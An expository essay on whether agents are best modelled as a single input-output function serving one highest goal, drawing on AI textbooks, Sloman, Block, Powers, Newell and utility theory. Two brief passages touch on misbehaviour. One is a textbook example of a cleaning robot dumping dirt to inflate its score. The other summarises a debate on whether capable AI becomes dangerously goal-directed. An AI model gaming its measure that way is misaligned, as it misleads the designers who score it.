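# Is an agent one function with one goal? Internal goals and outcomes attributed from outside

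## The picture of an agent as one function with one goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs, animals and companies are all agents in this sense. Theorists in computer science, economics and philosophy often picture an agent as a single function that turns inputs into actions, all of which serve one goal. They use this picture to define rational behaviour, and engineers use it to set up the problems on which they train machines. Some writers on AI risk use it to predict what very capable systems would do. Critics doubt that it fits real animals or machines.

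### One robot, two descriptions

Take a household robot that vacuums the floor, drives back to its charging dock when the battery runs low, and keeps clear of people.

On one description, the robot is a single function with a single goal. At every moment, a rule determines what the wheels and the brush do next from the history of camera images, bumper signals and battery readings. The goal is a clean floor. The robot recharges because a flat battery would stop the cleaning, and it steers round people because a collision would interrupt it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a kitchen robot in much this way. Its "singular goal" is to maximise a signal that measures cleanliness, and its other abilities arise in the service of that goal. They include perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them again, and enough social skill to get children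 to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* (2022) uses the same robot as the starting point for a critical reply.

On the other description, the robot is several controllers that share a body. One sends the robot to its dock when the battery charge falls below a threshold. Another turns it away from anything that moves nearby. A third runs the brush and steers the robot across the floor. A priority scheme determines which controller drives the wheels, and no controller contains a description of the whole job.

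The section *Hierarchical Control* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI works through a design of this sort for a delivery robot. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit and passes down the coordinates of the next one, with a limit of 200 time steps. The middle layer steers towards those coordinates but turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle. The bottom layer works the steering and reports the robot's position. Only the top layer uses place names, and it receives no whisker signal. Poole and Mackworth call the obvious alternative, a single chain from perception through reasoning to action, "a bad architecture", because reasoning about distant goals is too slow for the quick reactions needed to avoid obstacles. The household robot's controllers need not form a chain of command, but Poole and Mackworth's layers do, with a plan at the top.

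Both descriptions can be true of the same machine, and someone who watched it for an afternoon might not be able to tell which is more useful.

### The input-output function

The first description has an exact form. Let *O* be the set of inputs the robot can receive at one moment and *A* the set of actions open to it. An input-output function *f* assigns an action to every possible history of inputs:

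*a*ₜ = *f*(*o*₀, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

The function *f* is also called the "agent function" or "policy". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines it this way. Silver and colleagues do the same, except that their histories also include the agent's past actions. This makes no difference for a deterministic agent, because its earlier inputs already determine its earlier actions. For an agent that acts partly at random, *f* gives a probability for each action. The whole history matters because the latest input may not be enough to choose an action. When its battery is low, a robot that passed the dock a minute ago needs to move differently from one that has never seen the dock.

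Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig build their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* around this idea. The running example in its chapter *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its sensors register which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. Its function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table of this function needs a row for every possible history of inputs. There are four possible inputs at each step, so a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10⁶⁰². A three-line program produces the same actions. Russell and Norvig therefore distinguish the agent function, an abstract description of behaviour from outside, from the agent program, which actually runs on a machine. Many different programs can implement the same function.

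### Goals, scores and rewards

The definition of *f* does not include a goal. Describing goals requires further terms, several of which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | The household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A condition that a system's behaviour aims to bring about or maintain | A clean kitchen floor by six o'clock |
| Instrumental goal | A goal that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal | Getting to the dock, if the robot recharges only so that it can go on cleaning |
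| Highest goal | A goal that a system pursues for its own sake and that all its other goals serve | Clean floors, if charging and avoiding people both serve them |
| Performance measure | The standard by which someone outside the system scores how well it does | The designer's count of one point per clean square per time step |
| Utility function | An assignment of numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes | 10 for a room clean on time, 7 for a room clean but late, −50 for a collision |
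| Reward | The numerical signal that reinforcement learning uses to adjust a system's behaviour | A cleanliness score that reaches the robot during training |

In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth distinguish achievement goals, which must hold in some final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way. Their delivery robot can have one of each: "deliver coffee to Chris and make sure you always have power". A goal of keeping some quantity within bounds, such as the charge in a battery, is a homeostatic goal, and the robot never finishes it.

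A goal is either met or not, which is little help when goals conflict. A utility function scores every outcome on one scale. Suppose a person is standing in the hallway and the robot can either squeeze past or wait. If squeezing past causes a collision one time in ten and otherwise gets the room clean on time, its expected utility, using the values in the table, is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Waiting gets the room clean late, which is worth 7, so a robot that maximises expected utility waits. It squeezes past once the risk of collision falls below one in twenty. Because the utility function combines cleanliness, punctuality and people's safety into a single number, it is debatable whether the robot has one goal or three goals weighted against each other.

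Someone other than the agent, such as its designer, sets the performance measure. Russell and Norvig point out that if the designer scores the robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it can score highest by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. They advise designers to score the state of the floor instead. They describe an agent's utility function as essentially an "internalization of the performance measure", a copy of that measure inside the machine. If the copy is wrong, a robot that maximises it will score badly by the original.

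Reward also comes from outside the agent. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, using numbers that grade its performance. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a single number *R*ₜ that arrives at every time step, and the objective as some total of these numbers: a plain sum, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, or an average per step. They suggest that the kitchen robot's reward could come from a person who occasionally inspects the room. They count only the decision-making part as the agent, so the robot's body and the reward signal both belong to the environment.

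### Why the picture attracts

The definition is appealing largely because it is general. It covers a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that reads files and writes to a screen. It even covers a pocket calculator, though Russell and Norvig remark that calling a calculator an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. They offer the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

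The picture also keeps the mathematics simple. If behaviour is a function and success is a number, designing an agent is an optimisation problem in which the designer looks for a function with the highest expected score among those the available machinery can implement. A theorist can then compare a planner with a set of reflexes by their expected scores, or prove that no other agent would do better in a given environment.

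Russell and Subramanian give three reasons for starting with what an agent does and leaving open "whether it thinks at all". This approach lets researchers treat planning and reasoning as means to finding the right action, with no value of their own. It leaves room for the view that a system can act well without either. It also gives designers more freedom in how they specify subsystems, where they draw the boundaries between them and how they connect them. This third reason makes the approach a way of postponing questions about an agent's parts. Later in the same section, Russell and Subramanian define programs with internal states.

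Silver and colleagues also argue that a single goal explains why an agent has each ability and how its abilities fit together, whereas a separate objective for each ability specifies only what that ability does. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine them, but AlphaZero learned all of them by learning to win. The example is strong, but Go is a favorable case because its rules determine who has won, while no such rule determines when a household is going well.

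The abstract function also leaves out how to build an agent. Michael Wooldridge concedes this in a textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, that starts from the same function. He then immediately begins to break the agent into subsystems.

### Three separate claims

The picture combines three claims: that one function describes the system, that the system's behaviour serves one highest goal, and that something inside the system specifies this goal. Each claim needs different evidence, and either of the last two can be true without the other.

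That one function describes the system is a weak claim, and the robot with several controllers satisfies it easily. Collect everything the controllers store (the charging threshold, the map of the floor, the position of the last person detected) into one long internal state *i*. Let a rule *next*(*i*, *o*) update that state on each input, and let a rule *action*(*i*) choose the movement. Starting from *i*₀, the history of inputs fixes each later state in turn, and the last state fixes the action:

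*a*ₜ = *action*(*next*(… *next*(*next*(*i*₀, *o*₀), *o*₁) …, *o*ₜ))

The right-hand side depends only on the history and a fixed starting state, so it is an input-output function. Wooldridge states the general result that every agent with internal state is behaviourally equivalent to a plain function of histories, meaning that the two produce the same possible histories in every environment. The existence of *f* is therefore no evidence against separate controllers. The construction loses detail by treating many coexisting states that change separately, which the philosopher Aaron Sloman calls a molecular state, as a single atomic state.

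The claim that an agent's behaviour serves one highest goal is much stronger than the claim that it has one input-output function. Suppose the robot's brush breaks while its owner is away for a month. If the robot recharged only in order to clean, and its program could detect the fault, it would have no reason to keep docking. A robot with an independent charging controller would dock all month. Both robots have an input-output function, but only the first looks like a system with cleaning as its highest goal. An agent made of several parts can still have one goal. Poole and Mackworth note that one way to design a single agent is to build several interacting agents with a common goal, and Russell and Norvig say that one can sometimes prove that such a collection reaches the same optimal solutions as an undivided design.

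The claim that something inside the system specifies the goal is about mechanism, and behaviour can serve a goal without such a mechanism. The two-square vacuum cleaner is an example. Its designer awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. Russell and Norvig claim that its three-line program does at least as well as any other agent could, provided that the layout is known in advance, the sensors are accurate and clean squares stay clean. Yet the program contains no score and no description of a clean floor. If the designer now deducts a point for every movement, the program keeps moving between two clean squares and loses points at every step. A program that chose its actions by consulting a stored utility function would stop once someone had updated the function. A system could also have goals inside it but no highest goal. For example, a robot might store a target for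 its battery, a target for the floor and a minimum distance from people, with nothing to rank them or derive one from another.

In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig place the performance measure, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the user, and observe that some designs represent it explicitly while others leave it entirely implicit. Writing on reinforcement learning is often less precise. In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter by Poole and Mackworth, the agent works out what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward". Silver and colleagues describe the kitchen robot's singular goal in similar words, although their definitions put the reward signal in the environment. This wording is harmless as shorthand for the problem a designer has set, but the definitions are not evidence that a trained robot contains such a goal.

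One criticism of describing a system as a single function with a single goal is that it hides the interacting subsystems that produce the system's behaviour. The other is that it wrongly treats outcomes an observer picks out, such as survival or efficiency, as goals the system itself holds.

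## What a description by inputs and outputs leaves out

Any system with definite behaviour has an input-output function, however many parts it contains. Critics of the single-function picture can accept this and still object that someone could know a machine's complete function without knowing which part to repair when it misbehaves, or how it would behave after the repair.

### Two faulty thermostats

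In his position paper *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), Aaron Sloman argues that theorists learn more about a mind by treating it as a controller than as a computer, though some of its mechanisms may well compute. He builds his account up from the thermostat, which is simple enough to analyze completely.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms or cools, and a knob sets the temperature below which the strip switches on the heating. Sloman treats the bend as a belief-like state, because it follows the room's temperature, and the knob setting as a desire-like state, because the heating brings the room towards it. The comparison concerns causes and effects and does not require a thermostat to think.

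Suppose the knob points to 20 °C but the room keeps warming to 23 °C. The strip may read three degrees low, or the knob may have slipped on its shaft, so that it points to 20 when the mechanism is set to 23. In either case the heating comes on whenever the room is below 23 °C, so the two thermostats have the same input-output function. They also respond alike to the knob, since turning it down three degrees brings either room back to 20. But replacing the strip fixes only the thermostat whose strip is faulty. In Sloman's terms, that thermostat has a wrong belief-like state and the other has a displaced desire-like state, a difference that their shared function does not capture.

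Sloman extends the design to several loops. A greenhouse, for example, could have separate loops for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, each with its own sensor, setting and output. The controller's overall state is then molecular, because it consists of six states at once, and any of them can change while the other five stay the same. Giving each combination of the six its own label would treat the overall state as atomic.

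Loops can also share sensors and outputs. Suppose the temperature and humidity loops move the same roof vent, and one afternoon the greenhouse is too hot and too dry. The temperature loop pushes the vent open, the humidity loop pushes it shut, and it stops halfway. The controller's input-output function correctly pairs those readings with a half-open vent, but a gardener who understands the two loops can also work out that disconnecting the humidity loop will open the vent fully. On Sloman's account, a mind is more complicated still because it has processes that generate and compare its desire-like states, whereas a thermostat has only a knob that sets its target temperature.

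### Ten billion states or one hundred

A description that treats each condition of a system as a single, indivisible state quickly becomes very long. A system of ten parts, each of which can be in any of ten states, has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) possible states. Listing the states of each part separately takes only 10 × 10 = 100 entries, plus a description of how the parts are connected.

The same difference appears in the rules for how the system changes. If the system can receive four different inputs, a table of the whole system's next state for each present state and input has 4 × 10¹⁰ rows. Suppose instead that the next state of each part depends only on its own state, the states of two other parts and the input. Each part then needs a table of 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 rows, which makes 40,000 rows for all ten. Whether the atomic description is wasteful therefore depends on how the system's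 parts are connected. If every part depended directly on all ten, each part's table would be as long as the table for the whole system, and dividing the system up would save nothing.

The atomic description also hides similarities between states. If each of the ten billion states has an arbitrary label, a reader can't tell from the labels that two states differ in just one part. With the divided description, an engineer who replaces one part has to rewrite one table of 4,000 rows, but with the atomic description, the engineer may have to rewrite most of the table for the whole system.

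Philosophers of mind ran into the same problem with functionalism, the view that something is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to. Hilary Putnam's early version, machine state functionalism, described a mind by a table of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state *S*ᵢ and receives input *I*ⱼ, it goes into state *S*ₖ and produces output *O*ₗ". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains why this improved on behaviourism, which tried to define mental states by what people are disposed to do. A belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, and the table can include her other states.

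But it does so awkwardly, because a machine of this kind is in exactly one state at a time. A woman who expects rain and has a headache is in a different state from a woman who expects rain and has no headache, and nothing in the table marks the belief they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason most functionalists turned to another method, which defines a family of states together by their effects on one another and on behaviour.

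Sloman and Ron Chrisley (2003), in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness*, call the older view atomic-state functionalism and propose virtual-machine functionalism in its place. A virtual machine in this sense is a system that exists because software is running, such as a word processor or an operating system. It can contain many processes that run side by side at different speeds and affect one another. Some may have no outward effect for long periods, such as a spelling checker that runs while a careful typist makes no mistakes. The checker affects the word processor's input-output function only for input histories that contain a misspelling, which an observer of the careful typist would never see.

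### A conversation machine made of memory

The faulty thermostats share a function although their insides differ slightly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described two systems that also share a function but have very different insides. He used them to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

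Block imagines an hour's conversation by teletype. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A large and clever team lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. The machine that uses this list is very simple. When someone types a sentence A, it picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types the next sentence, B. When the person replies with C, it does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. In a variant, the team stores one reply to every possible remark, so the conversations form a tree and the machine only has to follow its branches.

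Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the team. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The machine stores the function defined in section one as a table with a row for every history. If the team worked out exactly what Aunt Bertha would type in every case, she and the machine would have the same input-output function for that hour. Block argues that the same method would work for a robot that acts as a person would, provided its senses sort the world into a finite set of signals that is detailed enough.

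One objection is that the machine is far too large to build. There are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's test might use 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so a merely possible machine can refute it. He adds that the laws of physics may allow the machine, for instance if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space. A smaller vocabulary and people's tolerance for bored or confused replies would also reduce the number of conversations needed.

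His reply succeeds against a definition, but the size of the table still matters for judging real systems. Any machine of practical size that converses as well as Aunt Bertha must use much less storage than the table, presumably by using the same piece of knowledge in many conversations. So if a system's memory is limited, good performance over a huge range of inputs is some evidence about how it works inside. Block considers a similar definition, on which intelligence means replying sensibly without an exponential growth in search. He answers that anyone who adopts it already agrees with him, because it sets a condition on how the system works inside.

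Another objection is that the machine runs out of conversation after an hour and a person does not. Block points out that people run out too, and that few could pass a test lasting ninety years. The critic may reply that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and kept wanting to answer. Block agrees, but notes that the critic must separate memory, motivation and language processing to say so, and someone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour alone cannot use those distinctions.

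### Changing the system instead of its inputs

Philosophers can disagree about the toaster verdict and still accept that very different internal mechanisms can compute the same function. The practical question is when the difference matters.

Internal structure matters when a part fails. If a fault wipes one branch of the tree, Block's machine fails in conversations that reach that branch and works as before in all others. An injury to Aunt Bertha's memory for names would affect every conversation in which a name came up.

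A system's internal workings also matter when someone wants to change it. Block remarks that the machine would have no information about recent events in the Middle East unless the programmers periodically reprogrammed it. Aunt Bertha can catch up by reading a newspaper, but the programmers would have to revise every stored conversation that might touch on the news.

Learning is a less obvious case, because the machine matches Aunt Bertha within the hour. If someone tells it a joke and later asks to hear the joke again, the stored conversations include the right answer. When the hour ends, the machine goes back to the top of the tree and a second visitor meets exactly the same machine, whereas Aunt Bertha will remember the joke. The function for one hour covers what she learns during that hour, but not what she will remember afterward.

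A description based on observed inputs and outputs also leaves out what a system would do with inputs that nobody has tried. Compare a program that adds numbers with a table of all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Strictly, they have different functions, since only the program can handle 100 + 1. An observer who tested only numbers up to 99 couldn't detect this difference from the results, but would see it immediately by looking inside.

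In the first two of these cases, the function does not help because removing or replacing a part changes the system, and the altered system has a new input-output function, *f*′. Two systems with the same original function, *f*, can have different *f*′ after the same kind of alteration. Learning and untried inputs raise a separate difficulty because the available description covers only some of the histories. A longer table would solve that problem, but it would not show what happens when a part breaks.

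### What an observer measures when behaviour affects its own causes

In the examples so far, someone knows the function or at least has a good sample of it. William T. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that psychologists often measure something other than this function and mistake it for a fact about the organism. His argument depends on feedback, in which a system's actions change its own inputs.

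Replace the on-off thermostat with one that varies the heating smoothly. Let *p* be the temperature it senses, *r* the temperature setting and *a* the heating output. The thermostat follows the rule

*a* = *K*(*r* − *p*)

where *K* is the strength of its response to a shortfall. The room obeys a rule too:

*p* = *g*·*a* + *d*

Here *d* is the temperature the room would have with no heating, and *g* is the number of degrees by which each unit of heating raises it. Both rules hold at once when the room has settled. Substituting the room's rule into the thermostat's gives

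*a* = *K*(*r* − *d*) / (1 + *K*·*g*)

With a setting of 20 °C, an unheated temperature of 5 °C, *g* = 1 and *K* = 99, the output is 99 × 15 / 100 = 14.85. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Change | *K* | *g* | *r* | *d* | Output *a* | Sensed temperature *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 99 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 14.85 | 19.85 |
| Thermostat responds about twice as strongly | 199 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 14.93 | 19.93 |
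| Heating has twice the effect on the room | 99 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 7.46 | 19.92 |
| Milder weather | 99 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 9.90 | 19.90 |
| Higher setting | 99 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 19.80 | 24.80 |

Doubling the thermostat's response changes the output by half a per cent, whereas doubling the effect of heating on the room roughly halves the output. When *K*·*g* is large, the formula comes close to *a* = (*r* − *d*)/*g*, which doesn't contain *K*. Plotting heating against the weather would give a straight line with slope −1/*g*, which depends on the heater and the room. An observer might mistake that slope for a property of the thermostat, which contributes only the set point *r* to the line.

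Powers reaches this result without assuming that the relationships are linear, as long as the system and its surroundings settle into a steady state. An experimenter varies a stimulus, finds that behaviour depends on it in a regular way, and credits the organism with a regularity that comes from its surroundings. Powers calls this mistake the "behavioral illusion".

His example is a bird with eyes fixed in its head, which it turns to follow a moving bug. The usual explanation is that the bug's position determines the image on the retina, which in turn drives the neck muscles. But if the bird follows the bug well, the image stays almost still on the retina, so the middle step in this chain barely changes as the bug moves. The precise match between the bug's angle and the head's angle comes from the geometry of light. Even if the bird's nerves and muscles responded unevenly, or differently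 from one day to the next, the angles would still match as long as the response was strong enough.

Powers applies the same reasoning to an animal that has to press a lever *n* times for each pellet of food. To keep its supply at *r* pellets a minute, it must press *n*·*r* times a minute. An animal that maintains two pellets a minute will press 20 times a minute when each pellet requires ten presses, and 40 times when each requires twenty. If the experimenter also adds *d* free pellets a minute, pressing should fall to *n*(*r* − *d*) times a minute and stop when *d* reaches *r*. Powers says that both predictions agree with what experimenters had seen, though he excludes schedules so demanding that the effort itself disturbs the animal. An experimenter who sees pressing double might conclude that the animal has changed, when only the number of presses required per pellet has changed.

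All this requires the response to be strong. Powers asked practised subjects to use a control stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed it with slow random movements. He measured the strength of their response by the loop gain, which is −*K*·*g* in the heating example, and found that it was typically −30 or stronger. At −30, treating the subjects as perfect controllers introduces an error of about 3 per cent. The subjects' control was strong, but this was only one kind of task, and Powers warns against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control.

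Powers also explains why such experiments can hide the set point, *r*. An experimenter asks the subject to keep the bar on a mark, and the subject agrees, but could just as well have held it an inch higher. Because everyone in the laboratory uses the same value of *r*, experimenters leave it out of their analysis, although it is the subject's main contribution to the result. Powers calls this internal setting a purpose, but whether every set point should count as a goal is a separate question.

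In a 1985 letter, published as *What's wrong with 'Behavioral Science'?* (2011), Powers denies that organisms have any characteristic input-output relationships, because their set points vary. He is right about fixed relationships between a stimulus and a response, but his argument does not rule out an input-output function over full histories. If earlier inputs changed the set point, the history includes them. If the change came from within, either the starting state accounts for it or the function gives probabilities. The thermostat's own rule, *a* = *K*(*r* − *p*), does not contain *g*. The misleading straight line relates heating to the weather, which the thermostat does not sense.

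The argument does show that the real function can be very hard to measure from outside. Suppose that *d* varies between 0 and 10 °C over a winter. With *K* = 99, the heating output varies between 19.8 and 9.9, while the sensed temperature moves only from 19.8 to 19.9. An observer would have to work out the thermostat's rule from a change of a tenth of a degree in the sensed temperature. An engineer could find *K* immediately by holding the sensor at 19 °C, an input the thermostat never receives in ordinary use. The output would go to 99 units if *K* is 99 and to 199 if *K* is 199.

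### Questions for which the function is enough

Defenders of the single-function picture can correctly reply that a function over full histories misses no behaviour. This holds even with a complication that Powers raises about time. If the heating jumped at every step to the value that the rule gives for the latest reading, it would start at 0, go to 1,485 and then to −145,530, and never settle. If it moves only a hundredth of the way from its present value to the new one, it reaches 14.85 in a single step and stays there. To do this, the thermostat must retain its present output, which is an internal state. But the history of readings and the starting value determine that state, so *f* still gives the right action.

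The reply holds for any question about what an unaltered system will do with given inputs. The function from inputs to outputs is all a buyer needs to tell which of two sealed vacuum cleaners leaves a cleaner floor, and all a theorist needs to prove that no other agent would score higher. It does not help the person who has to repair the vacuum cleaner or retrain it. In practice, nobody has the whole function. Even for the vacuum cleaner in a two-square world, the full table is far too long to write out, so people work from a sample of a system's behaviour and fill in the rest with assumptions, often about what is inside the system.

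A broader defence is that every useful model leaves things out. A greenhouse owner budgeting for gas doesn't need a wiring diagram. Powers's own results support this defence, because he predicts a range of lever-pressing rates from a single observation of *r* without describing the animal's nerves. His model is as abstract as the one he attacks, but it includes different details.

In the heating example, a modeller can leave out the exact value of *K*, because doubling it makes almost no difference to the output, but would need it to predict what happens when the sensor comes off the wall. Leaving out *r* is a mistake if anyone is likely to turn the knob, since raising *r* by five degrees increases the output by a third. The appeal to abstraction therefore works for questions on which the missing detail has little effect, and telling which questions those are takes some knowledge of the insides.

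Allen Newell's presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *The Knowledge Level* (1981), offered the most ambitious version of this defence. It proposed describing an agent at a level above programs and data structures, where the agent has only knowledge and goals. The principle of rationality connects the two. According to an online summary, Agent Communications Vault's *The Knowledge Level*, the principle is that an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals will choose that action. This prediction does not depend on how the agent stores its knowledge or works out what to do.

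If a household robot has the goal of charging its battery and knows that the dock is in the hall, Newell's principle predicts that it will go to the hall, whether it runs on a planner or a stack of simple controllers. If the owner moves the dock to the kitchen and the robot finds out, the principle predicts that it will go to the kitchen. A record of the robot's past movements would not have been enough to predict this change. A competent system's knowledge and goals are often a better guide to what it will do in a new situation than its past behaviour or its circuit diagram.

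The method is less reliable when a system has knowledge it cannot use. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, by Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, examines this problem in Soar, a program architecture intended to support general intelligence. Soar learns only by chunking, which turns the results of problem solving into new rules. The paper finds that Soar adequately handles knowledge of how to do things, but that significant questions remain about its knowledge of facts and past events, mainly because of this restriction. Predicting what such a system will do with a fact therefore requires some attention to its mechanism. The principle of rationality also does not determine what happens when two goals require opposite actions, as with the greenhouse vent. When Newell wanted to discuss representation, he switched to describing the agent as perceptual, memory, processing and motor systems.

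Newell's description also contains more than an input-output function, because it separates what an agent knows from what it is trying to achieve. Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. Someone who sees only that the heating comes on below 23 °C could attribute to the thermostat either a goal of 23 °C and an accurate reading, or a goal of 20 °C and a reading three degrees too low, since both predict the same heating.

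## Whether one highest goal can be found in any behaviour

A thermostat's heating record can fit more than one goal. More generally, any system's behaviour fits some utility function, so anyone who looks for a highest goal can find something to call one. Finding one is informative only if there are limits on what counts as a utility function.

### A utility function that a rock maximises

Take any system and its input-output function *f*. List every complete history of inputs and actions that it could go through. Give a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one *f* assigns, and utility 0 if any action differs:

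*U*(*h*) = 1 if *a*ₜ = *f*(*o*₀, …, *o*ₜ) at every step of *h*, and 0 otherwise

The system always acts as *f* assigns, so its history always has utility 1, which is the maximum, and the system therefore maximises *U*. A rock also maximises a utility function if that function gives 1 to the histories in which the rock lies still until something pushes it.

The construction has to score complete histories rather than individual steps. Suppose a household robot's function *f* sends it over the top of the stairs at step 10, which wrecks it. If the robot earned a point for each step on which it followed *f*, it would finish with 10 points. If it instead stopped at the edge on step 10 and then followed *f* safely for another 90 steps, it would finish with 99, so following *f* throughout would not maximise its score. Giving 0 to any history that contains a deviation from *f* removes the problem.

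Nobody can use *U* to predict anything, because writing it down requires knowing *f* first. For example, someone who wants to know whether the rock will roll in an earthquake has to find out what rocks do before they can assign the 1s.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against a familiar argument about the dangers of advanced AI. According to that argument, a very intelligent system will avoid wasting its own resources, and so will behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Such maximisers are said to be dangerous because they pursue their goals even when this harms people. Shah replied that everything maximises some utility function, including a robot whose motors twitch at random, so this property cannot be what makes a system dangerous. The danger comes from goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for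 goal-directed behavior*, describes this as consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely, which the twitching robot does not do.

Shah thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but that the reasons to expect this come from facts about people and training, not from any theorem about utility. Grace disagrees, arguing that the considerations behind such theorems still push systems towards goal-directed behaviour over time.

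### Restrictions that give the claim content

One way to rule out the rock's utility function is to let utility depend only on outcomes. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this in a setting where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot has time to reach either the dock or the cupboard, whether it starts in the hall or the kitchen. It finishes at the dock when it starts in the hall, and in the cupboard when it starts in the kitchen. If the dock is the better place to finish, the robot chose badly from the kitchen, and if the cupboard is better, it chose badly from the hall. A utility function over final positions therefore fits this behaviour only if it gives both places the same value.

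Any policy is optimal if all final states have equal value. An observer can rule out this explanation by making the robot use more of a resource for some choices than for others. Suppose the robot uses extra charge to reach the dock rather than the cupboard from the hall, and extra charge to reach the cupboard rather than the dock from the kitchen. If charge has any value, no utility function over final position and remaining charge fits both choices. This restriction still does not exclude the rock, which does as well as it can by any standard because it has only one action open to it at any moment, so an observer also needs to check that a system has alternatives before inferring a goal from its choices.

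We can also restrict the utility functions to simple ones. *measuring coherence of policies in toy environments 2* uses this idea to measure coherence by comparing two ways of drawing a policy at random. The first is to draw directly from all possible policies. The second is to draw a reward function, with simpler ones more likely, and then draw a policy that is optimal for it. A policy looks coherent if the second method is much more likely to produce it than the first.

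Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five squares. On each square it can stay or move to a neighbouring square, so it has two options on each end square and three on each of the others, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies. Suppose also that there are five reward functions, each of which gives a point for every step the robot spends on a different square. Each has exactly one optimal policy, which is to go to that square and stay there. Picking one of the 108 policies at random produces "go to the middle and stay" one time in 108. Picking one of the five reward functions at random and taking its optimal policy produces it one time in five, but never produces a policy of shuttling forever between two neighbouring squares.

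Requiring the reward function to be simple is not enough on its own. A function that gives one point per twitch has a very short description, and a robot that twitches constantly maximises it. Requiring the function to reward only outcomes excludes this case, because twitches are actions. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to write it.

An observer can also be required to fix the utility function in advance and then test it in new situations. Suppose the observer says the robot's goal is to be at the dock by midnight, then blocks the usual route. The robot might not look for another way round, which would count against that goal. The 0-and-1 function for the complete *f* can never fail this test, because it already includes the robot's response to every blocked route. But nobody has the complete *f*, and a 0-and-1 function built from last month's record assigns no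 values to histories outside that record, so it predicts nothing about the blocked route.

With all three restrictions, saying that a system has a highest goal means that a short description of some outcome, chosen beforehand, predicts what the system will do in circumstances where it could have done otherwise. This claim is interesting because it runs a real risk of being false.

### The conditions for a utility function

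Probabilities also give content to the claim that an agent has one highest goal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, identified four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these conditions to lotteries over histories.

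| Condition | What it requires | A robot that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | It has no preference at all between a cleaner floor and a quieter house |
| Transitivity | If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C* | It prefers the hall to the kitchen, the kitchen to the bedroom and the bedroom to the hall |
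| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into *A* and *B*, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged | It is indifferent about which of two tenants' rooms to clean, but would rather toss a coin than pick one |
| Continuity | If *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B* | It accepts no risk of a collision, however small, for the sake of a cleaner floor |

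An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The robot in the hallway meets the continuity condition, because it is indifferent between squeezing past and waiting when the risk of collision is one in twenty.

The theorem represents orderly preferences as numbers, but it gives no reason to have such preferences. The usual argument for having them is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent wants to make each trade, but together they leave it with a sure loss. For example, a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue one to a green one and a green one to a red one, strongly enough to pay a penny for each trade. Starting with the green stamp, she pays for the blue, then the red, then the green again. She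 ends up with the stamp she started with and three pence less. She can avoid this by refusing one of the trades, but then she is no longer acting on the preference she claimed to have.

This is a good argument against cyclic preferences for any agent that trades often. It does not extend easily to completeness, because an agent with no preference between two things has no obvious reason to pay to swap one for the other.

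### Two housemates and three flats

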